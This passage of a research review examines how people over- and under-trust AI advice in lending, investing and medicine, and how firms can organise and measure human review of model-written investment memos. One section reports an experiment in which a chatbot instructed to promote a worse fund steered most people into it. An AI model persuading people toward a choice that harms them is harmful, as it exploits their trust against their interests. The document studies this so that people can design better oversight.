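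The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four loans. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 79.2% of the time when they thought a banker had worked with the AI, and 68.3% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21.3 points for risky loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the latter could be due to chance.

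Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2024 to test whether customers followed advice more when a banker was involved because they expected the banker to improve it. They analysed 87 participants, all of whom saw the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. The banker's involvement again raised agreement, by 7.1 points. But participants had guessed beforehand that a banker working alone would be right less than 70% of the time, and their guesses about accuracy did not explain whose advice they followed. Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser, partly explained whose advice they followed, mostly among people who were unsure of their own decisions.

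The evidence that a banker's involvement persuades people is stronger than the evidence about why it does. Participants answered the questions about trust after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with an adviser because they had already followed the advice. The questions about trust in the adviser's competence also gave inconsistent results, which makes it harder to rule out that trust as an explanation.

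In this case the extra trust helped. Seven of the ten recommendations were correct, and customers who thought a banker had worked with the AI had payoffs about 45% higher than those who thought they had only the AI's advice. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would hurt customers if the advice were poor.

A signature on a research memo probably has a similar effect on the next reader. A portfolio manager who sees an analyst's name on the pump maker's memo will feel safer about buying, and so will a client who reads that people review everything the model writes. The bankers reassured customers in this way but did not make the advice more accurate, even though they assessed every loan themselves. An analyst who signs without reading would reassure people just as much, and more of them would act on the errors left in the memo. A signature is evidence of quality only if the firm has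 measured what its reviewers changed and how often they were right to change it.

### Investors who discount the machine

Other experiments find that people trust AI less than they trust human experts. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the largest, 1,800 people with investing experience gave the return they expected from the S&P 500 index over the next year, and then read a forecast of 5%. The text was nearly the same for everyone, but the researchers attributed it to analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or an AI model.

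People typically closed about half the gap between their own expectation and the forecast, so someone who started at the average expectation of 8.3% would come down to about 6.6%. They moved less when they read that the analysts had used AI, and they rated forecasts involving AI as less credible. Naming ChatGPT as the source did not help. In an experiment where people learned the source only after reading the forecast, they found it less credible once they learned it came from AI. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more than others to forecasts involving AI.

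This need not contradict the savings bank result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that adding a person to a machine's advice made it more persuasive, while Stradi and Verdickt found that adding a machine to a person's forecast made it less persuasive. Both results follow if people prefer a human source. The savings bank experiment also offers a rough test of the American finding, because one group saw the bankers' advice without learning that an AI had helped. Those customers followed it 5.4 points more often than customers who knew about the AI. That is consistent with the American result, although with 85 customers the gap may be chance. If disclosing AI help does make advice less persuasive, firms have an incentive to put a person's name on model-written research and say little about the model.

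Participants in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also entrusted somewhat less money to an AI adviser than to a human one. They gave the human adviser an average of €59,696 and the three versions of the AI adviser averages of between €51,673 and €56,020. The researchers tested this difference only as an exploratory comparison.

Yet people who say they distrust AI may still follow it once it argues a case. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, and fund B took 6 units and 3%. Before any change in the index, someone contributing 100 units a period keeps 89.2 of each contribution with A (98 × 0.91) and 91.2 with B (94 × 0.97). The index moves both funds equally, so B is better at this contribution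 whatever the index does. A is better for contributions up to 66 units.

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. After a conversation with a chatbot instructed to promote that fund, 87.2% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the worse fund, only 34.4% chose the better one. That share was almost the same, 35.2%, when people read that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank stood to gain from their choice. Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund were less effective than the chatbot, and 48.8% of people still chose the better fund. Using professional financial advisers narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

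Participants in Stradi and Verdickt's experiments had no practical way to check a forecast of next year's market, so they had little to judge it by except its source. In the fund experiment, participants had fees and calculations to consider and a fluent chatbot that could answer questions. This may be why people trusted forecasts less when they were labelled as AI but were persuaded by the chatbot, although the experiments also differed in task and year. A research memo is closer to the fund choice because it argues for a conclusion. Participants could have caught the chatbot's bad advice with two multiplications, but few memos are that easy to check.

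### Recruiters, cadets, doctors and loan officers

Participants in these puzzles and fund choices had little training for the task. Experiments on people doing something close to their own job began before ChatGPT. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés with algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people having less reason to stay alert as the machine improves.

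A simplified version of the argument shows how a better machine can lead to worse decisions. Checking is worth a reviewer's time if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss the error would cause and c the cost of checking. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer finds 90% of its errors. Then 0.5% of the decisions are wrong. If an improved machine is wrong only 2% of the time and the reviewer stops checking, 2% are wrong, four times as many. The same could happen with research memos, where most claims are correct and errors keep getting rarer. But L is much larger for a portfolio manager than for a hired recruiter, which makes checking worthwhile for longer.

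Training helps people reject wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task with an AI aid. When the task was easy and the aid was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public. Both figures are far below those in the puzzle experiments, presumably because people reject bad advice more readily when they can see the answer for themselves. Participants' self-reported knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

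In pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced people relied less on an AI's estimates. This protected them from its errors but may also have led them to underuse accurate advice. Time pressure strengthened the AI's influence, whereas in Shaw and Nave's puzzles people accepted wrong answers about as often with a deadline as without one. A fund should probably not assume that its reviewers will be as careful in results season as in a quiet month.

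Some experts barely react to a model's output. Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested in a randomised field experiment whether such arbitrary differences swayed college admissions decisions, finding that they largely did not. That is reassuring if the staff were weighing each application on its merits, but less so if they were ignoring the scores, since they would then ignore good scores too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did.

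Loan officers come closest to investment reviewers, because they judge whether a borrower will repay and the lender loses money when they are wrong. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators working with a highly accurate algorithm did better than either would have done alone. They gained from overriding it in a few cases, mainly where the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who could see those factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, rejecting fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Those who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

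The German savings bankers also overrode a machine but gained nothing, perhaps because they saw only a risk rating, while Lu's most successful loan evaluators saw reasons they could compare with the case. Loan officers may also know things that no file contains, such as how a shop's owner runs the business. Many lenders still rely on them to assess borrowers for whom such soft information is important, according to *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a paper on small-business lending. Officers presumably lose some of this advantage when they are tired, as a portfolio manager would after reading twenty memos in an evening.

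Effort matters outside finance too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

None of these experiments put a portfolio manager in charge of a fund's money, and records of working analysts' forecasts are a separate test. Still, the results suggest that people are likely to over-trust a machine when checking takes effort, the answer sounds plausible, and they learn of mistakes late or never. They are likely to under-trust it when they can judge its advice only by its source, when they have just seen it fail, or when they are experts relying on their own long record.

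For the analyst with the pump maker's memo, correcting the 14% margin is much like rejecting bad advice on an easy task. Finding the lost customer takes far more work, and the labelling experiment suggests that even a little extra work discourages people. The portfolio manager usually has only the memo's argument, so a well-argued mistake is most dangerous for that manager. The loan evaluators did well because they noticed when the machine's reasons did not fit the case, but a memo that leaves out the lost customer can still be consistent.

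## What happened to analysts' forecasts when AI tools arrived

Unlike participants in an experiment, sell-side analysts publish dated forecasts of a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by the number of shares), and the company later reports the real figure. Researchers can therefore check whether forecasts improved once analysts had AI tools. The results so far conflict. After the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its service, analysts who cited FactSet wrote fuller reports, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. In Italy, however, analysts forecast worse during the month in 2023 when the country banned ChatGPT.

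### Fuller reports, weaker forecasts

FactSet sells financial data to banks, brokers and funds. In December 2023 it introduced Mercury, a chatbot that answers questions from FactSet's databases and draws charts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, collected 162,862 research reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept the reports they could match to a new earnings forecast, which left 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo wrote about 60% of the reports, so the results depend heavily on those two banks.

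The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two students who checked a sample of 198 passages disputed about 3% of the sources, 11% of the topics and 9% of the methods. The researchers then compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after Mercury's launch:

effect = (FactSet after − FactSet before) − (others after − others before).

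The subtraction removes the effect of any change that affected both groups equally, such as a turn in the economy. The full calculation also adjusts for differences between companies, analysts and brokers.

By this measure, the number of sources in reports citing FactSet rose by 26%, topics by 24% and methods by 21%. Much of this is because the reports were longer, and among reports of similar length the gains shrink to roughly 12%, 9% and 10%. The reports were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement, against a sample average of 29%, and the extra trading around their release was about a fifth smaller. These last two results don't hold in a stricter comparison within the same month, but the fall in accuracy does.

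Xue and colleagues score each forecast against those of other analysts who covered the same company in the previous 90 days:

accuracy = (median error of those analysts − the analyst's own error) / standard deviation of their errors.

A positive score means that the analyst did better than the median. After Mercury's launch, the scores of reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to the others, with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The average report in the sample scored 0.435. If analysts' errors on a company have a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, that report's forecast was about 4.4 cents closer than the median. The fall takes away 1.6 cents of that lead, or about a third.

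The estimated fall ranges from 0.074 to 0.201 across the study's main variants, and two of the smaller estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The timing is more persuasive. The two groups hardly differed in the four quarters before the launch. A gap opened in early 2024, widened to about 0.23 by the middle of the year and was still about 0.2 when the data ended in October.

A broker would struggle to detect a change this small in its own records. Forecast scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the broker would need roughly 1,400 forecasts with the tool and 1,400 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A typical team in the sample issues about 110 forecasts a year.

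### The argument that analysts had too much to read

Xue and colleagues think Mercury gave analysts more material than they had the attention to weigh. Their argument starts with conflicting evidence in the reports, where GPT-4o-mini had also marked whether each source, topic or method pointed to higher or lower earnings. After the launch, the evidence in reports citing FactSet conflicted slightly more, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. But conflict rose by only 0.016 on the study's scale, and each full point of conflict goes with a loss of 0.256 in accuracy. The rise in conflict would therefore explain a loss of about 0.004, less than 3% of the fall in accuracy.

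The researchers gave more weight to which analysts did worse. They split the sample by three signs of a heavy workload, then repeated the analysis with machine-generated forecasts.

| Heavier / lighter workload | Analysts, heavier | Analysts, lighter | Machine, heavier | Machine, lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers many / few companies | −0.174 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Small / large team | −0.191 | −0.020 | −0.002 | 0.073 |
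| Revises forecasts for several companies / one company that day | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.031 | −0.005 |

In all three splits, the analysts with more to do lost more accuracy, but the differences are uncertain. Xue and colleagues report p-values of 0.029, 0.069 and 0.092 from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. Two-tailed values would be about twice as large, and none would fall below 0.05. The three splits together are better evidence than any one of them, but they probably overlap, since an analyst who covers many companies will often revise several forecasts on the same day.

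The machine in the last two columns is a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its 66 inputs included counts of the positive and negative evidence in each report, the company's past results and other analysts' recent forecasts. It made smaller errors than the analysts, and its accuracy did not fall after Mercury arrived. Xue and colleagues reason that worse information in the reports would have made the machine less accurate too, so the problem must lie in how people handled the information.

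That test is sensible but fairly crude. The machine received only a count of which way a report's figures pointed, not the figures themselves. If an analyst had copied a 14% margin where the true one was 11%, the count might have been the same. Past results and other analysts' forecasts also predict earnings well by themselves, so they would keep the machine accurate even if the reports had got worse. A further flaw, which Xue and colleagues concede, is that the machine was trained partly on data from later periods than those it was predicting.

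They also tested several rival explanations. The evidence in reports citing FactSet predicted later earnings just as well as it had before, and the text was no more repetitive and no harder to read. Accuracy did not change in reports that cited the rival vendors Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ. Bloomberg had introduced AI summaries of earnings calls in January 2024, a month after Mercury, so the change seems particular to FactSet rather than common to every data service with an AI feature.

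### Citing FactSet is not the same as using Mercury

The researchers could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether the analyst had used Mercury. They argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because including analysts who cited FactSet without using Mercury would dilute the effect. That follows only if nothing else changed for the analysts who cited FactSet.

FactSet's own announcements suggest that few analysts could have used Mercury at first. Xue and colleagues write that it became available to existing subscribers at no extra cost. But FactSet (2023) announced a "beta release" for junior bankers, as part of a preview programme with "a number of its premier banking clients", and funds would have to wait until the spring of 2024. Xue and colleagues also report that FactSet's AI preview programme had reached just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year.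 FactSet had nearly 8,000 clients in total. A search agent built on Mercury was not due across the whole platform until early 2025, according to WatersTechnology's *FactSet launches conversational AI for increased productivity*. The study also lists Pitch Creator, which assembles presentations, among Mercury's first features, but FactSet (2025) launched it in January 2025, after the study's data end.

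Some of those 50 clients may well be large brokers in the sample, and clients could eventually build Mercury into their own systems. But if one in ten of the reports citing FactSet had drawn on Mercury and the rest were unaffected, accuracy in that tenth would have had to fall by 1.57 to produce the overall fall of 0.157. That is more than three times the average lead over the median, which is hard to believe of a chatbot that looks up data. The reports also became richer almost at once, with written sources up by 2.1 per report in the first quarter of 2024, nearly the full 2.3 that the study finds for the whole period.

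So either many more analysts had Mercury than the announcements imply, or something else changed among those who cited FactSet. Some may have switched data suppliers, since the share of reports citing FactSet doubled over these months, from about 25% to about 50%, while citations of Refinitiv dropped quickly. The effect on accuracy remains when Xue and colleagues compare reports from the same broker in the same month, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They have only weak direct evidence that analysts used the AI. It includes an interview with a junior analyst who uses FactSet's AI every day, and three measures of AI-like writing. Two of the measures moved in the expected direction, though neither change was quite statistically significant, and the third moved the other way.

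### Whether overload is automation bias

If Mercury did cause the fall, it could have done so through overload or automation bias. An overloaded analyst reads the material but judges it poorly, while an analyst with automation bias accepts the machine's answer without judging the material. In the pump maker's case, the overloaded analyst has the lost contract among two dozen other sources and gives it too little weight. The analyst with automation bias never learns of the lost contract, because the memo left it out.

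A heavy workload can produce either mistake, but the two don't always occur together. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a time limit made people worse at finding right answers but didn't make them accept more wrong ones.

Xue and colleagues believe they have excluded a lack of review, because accuracy fell no more in reports published within three days of the earnings announcement than in slower ones. But speed is a poor measure of review, since an analyst can spend a week on a report without checking a number. Distinguishing automation bias from overload would require a log of Mercury's answers. Bad forecasts that repeated its mistakes would indicate automation bias, while those that combined its correct answers badly would indicate overload. A firm would want to know the cause before choosing a remedy. The researchers recommend tools that rank and reconcile evidence, and fewer companies per analyst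 at busy times. Ranking helps an analyst who has too many sources, but it might harm one who tends to accept whatever comes first.

### Studies that find gains

The best evidence that AI helps analysts comes from Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for about a month from the end of March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and still had access. During the ban, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. They also issued fewer forecasts, and those they did issue were less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted, as one would expect if ChatGPT was the cause. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's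 summary of an earlier draft, reports a 29% drop in the number of forecasts and mentions that some analysts may have got round the ban, in which case the true effect was larger.

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the kind of tool. ChatGPT in early 2023 mostly took over routine work such as summarising, which frees attention, while Mercury supplies more data, which takes up attention. Evidence from software development supports the idea that the same tool can help or hinder. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 developers in Italy and other European countries through the same ban. Without ChatGPT, experienced developers became less productive on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work.

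There are other ways to reconcile them. People who have rearranged their work around a chatbot will do badly for a few weeks when it disappears, even if they did just as well before they had it. A one-month ban can't separate that disruption from the tool's lasting value.

The comparison groups may matter even more, because both studies measure analysts against their peers. By 2024, analysts who did not cite FactSet could use ChatGPT or their employer's own AI tool, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. They treat this as another reason why their estimate is conservative, but that is true only if every AI tool changes accuracy in the same direction. If ChatGPT improves forecasts, as the Italian evidence suggests, and analysts citing FactSet used it less than their peers, their relative accuracy would fall even though their forecasts were no worse than before. Nobody has published the data on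 which tools analysts used that would settle this.

Hedge funds seem to gain from AI too. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) summarises a study by Sheng and co-authors, which found that hedge funds widely adopted ChatGPT and that those using it earned higher risk-adjusted returns. Most of the gain went to the more sophisticated funds. These funds may simply adopt new tools sooner, but they may also be better at telling which of a model's ideas to ignore. Higher returns don't necessarily mean better forecasts, because a fund can profit from one good idea that AI turned up even if its average estimate is no more accurate.

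Li and Yu also describe work by Cao and co-authors, who built an "AI analyst" from company disclosures and industry and economic data. It predicted share returns better than most human analysts, especially where information was plentiful and clear. Human analysts still did better on companies in financial distress or with mostly intangible assets, such as brands and patents, and combining human and AI forecasts greatly reduced extreme errors. Most firms say they want a similar division of labour. But the study combined the forecasts statistically, so it does not show that an analyst reading a model's output would weigh it equally well.

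Research on Seeking Alpha, a website where mostly non-professional writers publish stock analysis, is harder to classify. Xue and colleagues list a 2026 study of the site by Bradshaw and co-authors among those that show benefits from AI, but the finding they quote is that investors reacted less to AI-generated reports. This matches the weaker trading around reports citing FactSet. Investors may have learned less from the AI-generated reports, or they may have discounted text that seemed machine-written.

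### What analysts say, and what detectors find

In a 2025 survey by Christ, Kim and Yip, which Xue and colleagues cite, 58% of professional analysts were still reluctant to use generative AI in their research, 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias, and only 9% said it improved their forecasts. In a separate study by Blankespoor and co-authors, 54% of investors who used AI to process information worried about its reliability.

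The 9% is surprisingly low compared with the Italian result. Analysts may value the tools for saving time and not have noticed any effect on accuracy, which is plausible because detecting one takes many forecasts. A survey also can't show whether worried analysts open the filings to check.

Published reports contain very little text that software detects as AI-written. Li and Yu ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 32,516 reports that 811 analysts at 19 brokers issued in 2023 and 2024. It flagged 105 reports (0.3%), 29 of them as wholly AI-written. Fifty-nine analysts (7%) had at least one flagged report.

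Even that small number may be too high. Li and Yu chose Pangram because it works well when set to mislabel no more than 0.5% of human-written texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 163 of 32,516 human-written reports, more than the 105 it flagged in total. Its real error rate on analysts' prose must therefore be lower, but many of the 105 flags could still be mistakes.

However, the figure far understates how much analysts use AI. A detector analyses only the wording, so it will miss an analyst who has a model summarise a filing, find comparable companies or suggest a growth rate, and then writes the report unaided. It will also miss some text that a person has edited. And the sample stops in 2024, before some large firms had given their staff AI tools. Goldman Sachs, for example, launched an internal assistant for its analysts and bankers around January 2025. A supervisor who wants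 to know which reports drew on a model will have to ask the analysts or keep logs.

Li and Yu used the flags to test whether analysts who used AI had shifted towards the models' views on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. They first gave a range of language models survey questions about these issues. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models rated the importance of environmental and social issues to a company's value at 2.84 on average, compared with 2.29 for professional fund managers. Before their first flagged report, analysts who used AI gave buy ratings to companies with an average ESG score of 4.17 from the ratings firm MSCI. Afterwards the average was 4.52. These analysts also became more optimistic about high-scoring companies than other analysts covering the same ones.

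This may be automation bias that no fact check would catch, since a buy rating on a company with a good ESG score is not an error. But writing about ESG could instead have caused the detector to flag the reports. About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, against 36% of the rest. Writing about sustainability tends to be formulaic, and a detector is likely to mistake formulaic prose for a machine's. An analyst who became interested in sustainability for other reasons would then write more about it, recommend more companies with good ESG scores and set off the detector without using AI.

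## How to organise a review that catches errors, and measure it

A firm that wants its reviewers to catch a model's errors can ask them to record a view before they see the memo, decide which claims they must trace to the source, and limit how many memos each person takes on. It can also require someone to argue the opposite case, pay reviewers for the errors they catch and tell them about the ones they miss. Almost all the experiments behind these methods took place outside finance, with doctors, scientists and people recruited online. Their results are more useful for choosing what to try than for predicting how much a firm will gain, so the firm also has to measure how well its own review works.

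### Deciding before seeing the memo

People who stop to think before they see a machine's answer are harder to mislead. In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and reasons at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

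When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once chose its ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three slower designs. The slower designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, well short of the 49% among people with no AI. The three designs worked about equally well, so the pause may matter more than writing an answer down.

Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time in the slower designs and 56% in the ordinary one, so the gain almost disappeared. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the improvement on those alone would have raised overall accuracy by about five points. People must have lost nearly as much by following correct advice less often. They also found the slower designs more complex to use.

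Doctors who answered before consulting a model did no better overall than doctors who saw its analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better. The model alone scored 87%, so there was little bad advice to resist, and some doctors may have stuck to their first answer.

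In the trial, doctors who answered before consulting the model pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it didn't. A fund should therefore keep the reviewer's first view out of the model's prompt.

Slowing people down doesn't always help, even when the advice is wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs meant to slow people down failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The German savings bankers first judged every loan on their own and still did no better than the machine.

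A short first record still seems worth having, because it takes little time and the fund can use it later to measure the review. The doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, 688 seconds against 631. Reading a company's filing takes much longer, but the reviewer should be doing it anyway. For the pump maker, the record could give the reported margin, the largest customers and the analyst's own view of the shares in three lines. An analyst who has just written down a margin of 11% will probably question a memo that gives 14%.

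### Tracing claims to the source

The design of the checking tool affects what people catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from how often each group accepted answers and how often it judged them correctly, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

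| What people saw | Seconds per check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

People checked answers fastest but least accurately when they saw the model's explanation. The model had been told to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, so a model told to look for faults might do less harm. Showing the relevant paragraphs from the article was a good compromise for simple facts, although people who saw them rejected about one right answer in six. For summaries and lists, people judged best with the whole article. A fund's tool could therefore show the relevant passage beside each figure and send the reviewer to the full filing for a claim such as "margins rose because of pricing".

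Ease of checking probably explains much of this. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to choose the true exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was drawn on the maze, because they could see it pass through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help. In a small follow-up, the tool coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. A memo could do something similar by printing the adjusted margin next to the reported one.

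But people may not act on what they see. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links each claim in a model's text to evidence in the source papers and marks unsupported claims and omissions. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations, but they made no more changes to its text. This seems to have been mainly because they lacked time and the screen was cluttered. Ordinary citations may even do harm. Research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that sources make people more confident in an answer, and that people often don't open them.

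A firm can deal with this by having reviewers type in the key figures from the filing before the tool shows the memo's version. That would be tedious for 54 claims but bearable for ten.

### How many memos one person can review

At two minutes per claim, checking a memo with 54 claims takes 108 minutes, so ten memos would take 18 hours. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can check every claim in four memos. That leaves 48 minutes, and the reviewer has not yet read any filings to find what the memos omit.

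A full check may nevertheless be worth its cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does the arithmetic for a short financial brief, pricing each lookup at three minutes and each error that escapes at ten hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it pays if the chance of an error is above

27 / 600 = 4.5%.

At the same prices, a full check that takes 108 minutes is worthwhile if more than 18% of memos contain errors. Luo and colleagues found errors in about 40% of memos, so by this calculation every memo should get a full check, and ten a day is too many. However, the calculation assumes that a full check finds every error and that all errors do equal harm. A wrong margin can do far more harm than the loss of ten hours' work, while a wrong number of factories does none.

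Software can do much of the checking. In Luo and colleagues' results, it refuted fewer than one claim per memo on average, could not settle four and only partly verified 19. Reviewing the refuted and unsettled claims takes a person about ten minutes per memo. Including the partly verified claims raises this to 47 minutes, so ten memos would take 470 minutes, nearly the whole working day. Since the software also mislabels some claims, a person should check the most important figures whatever their labels.

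The remaining claims need ranking. A sensible order is

priority = chance that the claim is wrong × change in the company's value if it is / minutes to check it.

A review of the pump memo starts with the margin and the long-term growth rate, because a mistake in either can change the valuation by a fifth or more. Cash flow, debt and the number of shares also belong near the top, as does any statement that one of these is "not disclosed". Claims that explain the figures come next, and background on the company's history comes last.

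Suppose the reviewer has ten memos to check and 48 minutes for each. Keeping 20 minutes to read the notes leaves time for 14 claims. The reviewer should not give up the 20 minutes to check more claims, because the memo doesn't mention the lost customer and the reviewer won't find it by checking the memo's claims, however they are ranked.

Some evidence suggests that a few well-chosen checks can catch many errors. *Counting the Bandages* also tested a reviewer with a limited number of lookups. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, though, and people may choose different lookups.

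The review workload also depends on the model, even when accuracy is nearly the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A fund that changes its model should recalculate its reviewers' workload, particularly since the analysts with the most to do lost the most accuracy after Mercury arrived.

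### Arguing the opposite case

Some firms will want the model to argue against its own recommendation. The counterargument takes almost no effort to produce and a few minutes to read. Research cited by Irons and colleagues suggests that presenting the case for and against a claim can reduce over-reliance without removing it. But the chatbot that sold people the worse index fund shows that a fluent argument can persuade people of either side. The models that kept their preferences despite contrary evidence might also argue only weakly against those preferences, and a weak case against buying could reassure a portfolio manager more than no case at all.

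It may be better to make the reviewer challenge the AI's reasoning themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI supplied a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it worked less well. Doing both was no better than looking for assumptions alone.

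For the pump maker, the reviewer would write down what has to be true for the recommendation to hold. Sales have to stay roughly level, which requires keeping the big customers, so there is reason to search the notes for mentions of customers. If the firm also wants the model to argue the opposite case, it could count only the points that cite facts from the filing that the memo omitted.

### Paying reviewers and telling them what they missed

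Paying people for correct answers makes them check more. In another of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers also improved when they were given a bonus and immediate feedback. For well-paid fund staff, the feedback may well matter more than the bonus.

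Reviewers struggle to stay alert for rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that the rarer a target was, the more often people missed it. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of cases. Errors in memos are much rarer than that, so a reviewer may read a whole memo that contains none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends planting faults to keep reviewers in practice.

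A reviewer who gets a bonus for each error found can earn it by flagging everything, so the firm would have to count false alarms as well.

### What an override rate can and can't show

The override rate, or the share of a model's recommendations that a reviewer changes, does not show how well the reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who changes 2% of recommendations may be inattentive, or the model may be right 98% of the time. A high rate is no more informative. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 calls, ten of them wrong, and each overrides ten, a rate of 10%. One rejects nine wrong calls and one right one, while the other rejects one wrong call and nine right ones.

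*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Measuring it requires both the share of wrong advice that people accept (over-reliance) and the share of right advice that they reject (under-reliance). In the example, the first reviewer accepts 10% of the wrong calls and the second accepts 90%. To calculate either share, a firm has to know which calls were wrong.

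If reviewers record a first view, the firm can also measure how far the memo moves them. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives the usual formula, the weight of advice:

weight = (final view − first view) / (advice − first view).

An analyst who expects growth of 2%, reads 4% in the memo and settles on 3.5% has given the memo a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the memo, and 1 means the analyst fully adopted its figure. The paper cites research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors judging cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. The right weight depends on how good the advice is, so neither figure is a target.

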